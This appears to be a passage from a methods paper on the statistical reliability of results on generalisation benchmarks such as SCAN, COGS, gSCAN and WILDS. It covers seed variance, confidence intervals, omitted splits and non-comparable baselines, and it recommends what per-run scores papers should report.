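Two runs with the same settings can give very different OOD scores, so a paper's average depends partly on which seeds its authors happened to use. A 95% interval around an average shows roughly how large this uncertainty is. Its half-width is

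t × s / √n,

where n is the number of runs, s is their standard deviation, and t is a factor that is larger when n is small, because a few runs give only a rough estimate of s.

| Result | Average | Standard deviation | Runs | t | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gSCAN, split B, baseline | 54.96% | 39.39 | 3 | 4.30 | ± 98 points |
| COGS, transformer | 35% | 6 | 5 | 2.78 | ± 7 points |
| Camelyon17, ERM | 70.3% | 6.4 | 10 | 2.26 | ± 5 points |

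The interval for gSCAN's split B runs from −43% to 153%, so it includes every possible accuracy. The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which can't be right for scores this spread out between 0% and 100%. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the formula, because with three runs and a standard deviation of 39.39, the best and worst runs must have been at least 68 points apart. The baseline learned to find yellow squares in some runs but not others, and three runs are too few to tell how often it does. We also can't conclude from the averages that GECA, at 34.92%, did worse than the baseline.

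On COGS, the transformer scored 35% and the LSTM 32%, each over five runs with a standard deviation of about 6 points. The 95% interval for the difference is 3 ± 9 points, so these results don't show which model is better. If the true difference were 3 points, researchers would need more than 30 runs of each model for the 95% interval to exclude zero. The bidirectional LSTM scored 16% with a standard deviation of 8 points. It is 16 ± 10 points below the ordinary LSTM, an interval that does exclude zero.

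Five runs can also miss the worst outcomes. When Csordás and colleagues changed the seed in Kim and Linzen's code from 1 to 2, the transformer's accuracy fell to 2.5%, more than five standard deviations below the published average. They found that the results also depended on the type of graphics processor. Early stopping seems to have caused much of this instability, because their own models, trained for a fixed 50,000 steps, had a standard deviation of only about 1 point in the best configuration.

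On Camelyon17, ERM scored 70.3%, Group DRO 68.4% and CORAL 59.5%. If all three vary equally between runs, ERM's lead is 1.9 ± 6.0 points over Group DRO and 10.8 ± 6.0 over CORAL. This is good evidence that CORAL did worse than ERM, but not that Group DRO did. With three runs instead of ten, the interval for ERM's score would widen to ± 16 points. WILDS's *Get started* page advises developers not to try out methods on Camelyon17 alone, because test results vary so much between seeds. Developers may be tempted to do so because one run takes only about two hours.

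Papers also use ± for different quantities. Kim and Linzen give standard deviations, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz give standard errors (s / √n), and Keysers and colleagues give 95% intervals. The five transformer runs on COGS could therefore appear as 35 ± 6, 35 ± 2.7 or 35 ± 7.4.

Csordás and colleagues list their average on CFQ's MCD splits as 20% ± 14, next to the earlier 19% ± 1. Most of the 14 points comes from differences between the splits rather than from an unstable model. The model scored about 40% on MCD1 and about 10% on the other two, and the standard deviation within each split was at most 4 points. Scores also depend on the choice of average. For one of their transformers on the modified SCAN length split, they give a median of 61% in one table and a mean of 72% in another.

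Reporting the best of many networks adds a different kind of error, because the top score partly reflects luck. On SCAN's length split, the best of Lake and Baroni's 180 architectures scored 20.8%, while their best overall architecture scored 13.8%. The 20.8% figure shows what is possible on that split. But if all 180 architectures had the same true accuracy and each average had a standard error of 2 points, the highest average would be about 5 points too high by chance alone. The 13.8% figure is a better guide to how a network chosen in advance would do, though Lake and Baroni also chose that network by its test results.

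Most error bars leave out the effect of a lucky hyperparameter search, because researchers fix the hyperparameters and then vary only the seed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their entire study three times, including the random hyperparameter search and the data split, and trained 45,900 networks in all. Their standard errors therefore also include luck in the search.

### Results that papers leave out

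A benchmark's designers usually report every split, but later papers often report only some of them. The table includes one later study per benchmark. Because this sample is small and was not chosen at random, we can't use it to estimate how common each omission is.

| Benchmark | Later study | Scores reported | Left out | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | Csordás and colleagues | Length split, with several limits | "Jump", "around right", MCD splits | 5 |
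| CFQ | Csordás and colleagues | Longer queries and each MCD split | None of the MCD splits | 5 |
| gSCAN | Gao and colleagues | Splits B to F, and H | Split G (a new adverb) | 6 |
| COGS | Csordás and colleagues | Average over the 21 cases | Scores for individual cases | 5 |
| WILDS | Irie and colleagues | iWildCam and FMoW | The other eight datasets | 3 |

Csordás et al. and Irie et al. also report in-distribution accuracy. Leaving out the scores for each case is a serious omission for COGS, because the overall score of 81% includes a score of zero on the structural cases. If another model scored 85% overall, readers could not tell without case scores whether it had learned anything about new structures.

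Gao and colleagues' omission of split G is easier to interpret, because every model tested on it at the time scored close to zero. Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt reported only splits B, C and E, which test whether the agent finds the target. These splits suited their method, but the results don't show whether it made the agent's movements worse, as Gao and colleagues' network seemed to do on split H.

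iWildCam and FMoW, which most of the later CLIP studies also used, are a poor stand-in for the other eight WILDS datasets. A method that looks reliable on FMoW may fail on Camelyon17, for example, where ID accuracy is a much worse guide to OOD accuracy.

Computing time probably explains some of the missing datasets. According to the running times WILDS lists, training and evaluating ERM once on all ten datasets takes about 67 hours on one graphics processor. Three repetitions of a search over 20 settings, as in DomainBed, would take about 4,000 hours, or more than five months. The official evaluation script skips any dataset without predictions, so it will produce results for a method tested on only one or two.

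Some in-distribution (ID) scores are also hard to report because three of the ten WILDS datasets have no ID test set. Camelyon17 has only an ID validation set, and OGB-MolPCBA and CivilComments have neither. Developers using these three have to make their own ID comparison or leave out the gap between ID and out-of-distribution scores.

### Changed tests and copied baselines

Scores reported under the same benchmark name can come from different tests. On SCAN, Csordás and colleagues used a modified length split, and Zhou and colleagues tested one language model on only 100 commands. On COGS, Drozdov and colleagues used logical forms without variables, and ReCOGS changes both the logical forms and the scoring. These changes may be reasonable, but the resulting scores aren't directly comparable with scores from the original tests.

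Sometimes it isn't clear which test a paper used. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* describes iWildCam as having 201,399 training images from 323 cameras and 60,029 test images from 91 others, a total of 261,428 images from 414 cameras. The official dataset has only 203,029 images from 323 cameras, 243 of which supply the training images. Either the description is wrong, or the paper used other data and its scores can't be compared with the official ones.

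Even when a benchmark's data stays the same, scores from different papers may not be comparable. When WILDS 2.0 added unlabelled examples, its maintainers described all earlier results as "directly comparable" because the labelled data and the scoring had not changed. But ERM's accuracy on Camelyon17 is 70.3% in the original paper and 82.0% in the WILDS 2.0 paper, which trained ERM with data augmentation. A method that reaches 80% with augmentation would look about ten points better than ERM if compared with the older figure, but two points worse if compared with the newer one.

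Small changes in shared code can have a similar effect when methods' scores are close. ERM's average in DomainBed is 67.0% in the original study but 66.6% in *SAND-mask* (2021), with the same selection rule. This 0.4-point difference is twice the best method's lead over ERM in the original study.

Copied figures can be imprecise too. Csordás and colleagues had to read the earlier CFQ result on longer queries (about 66%) off a chart, because Keysers and colleagues did not print the number. Irie and colleagues took the score for Fish from the WILDS leaderboard, as its developers recommended. Two papers list different scores for Kuo and colleagues' network on gSCAN's split D.

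A public table can avoid some of these problems by stating its rules. One example is GOOD, a benchmark of shifts in graph data (such as molecules or networks of linked items). According to its *Leaderboard* page, it chooses settings by the average of three runs, selects models on OOD validation data and reports ten test runs with standard deviations. On one of its tests, ERM scores 63.80% with a standard deviation of 10.36, and a method called VREx scores 66.53% with a standard deviation of 4.04. The difference of 2.7 points is smaller than its standard error, which readers can calculate from these figures as about 3.5 points, so there is no good reason to rank VREx above ERM on that test.

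### What a paper would need to report

For a useful comparison, readers need four pieces of information about each model:

- the version of the dataset, the exact split, the number of test examples and the output format
- the data used to choose the settings and the checkpoint, and the number of settings tried
- the ID and OOD scores of every run
- the same scores for a standard network that the authors trained themselves, with the same selection rule and the same number of trials

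Individual run scores take up little space, and readers can calculate the mean, median, standard deviation and interval from them. An average over several splits or cases is not enough on its own, but some cases can be combined without hiding much.

| Benchmark | Smallest useful set of scores from each run |
|---|---|
| SCAN | Random split, "jump", "around right", original length split, each of the three MCD splits |
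| CFQ | Random split, MCD1, MCD2, MCD3 |
| gSCAN | Each split from A to I |
| COGS | ID test, average of the 18 lexical cases, each of the three structural cases |
| WILDS | ID and OOD scores for each dataset, with the type of ID comparison |

For COGS, this means reporting five numbers per run, or 50 for five runs each of a new model and a standard transformer. Readers could then tell whether a rise from 81% to 85% came from new structures, familiar structures with new words, or chance differences between random seeds.
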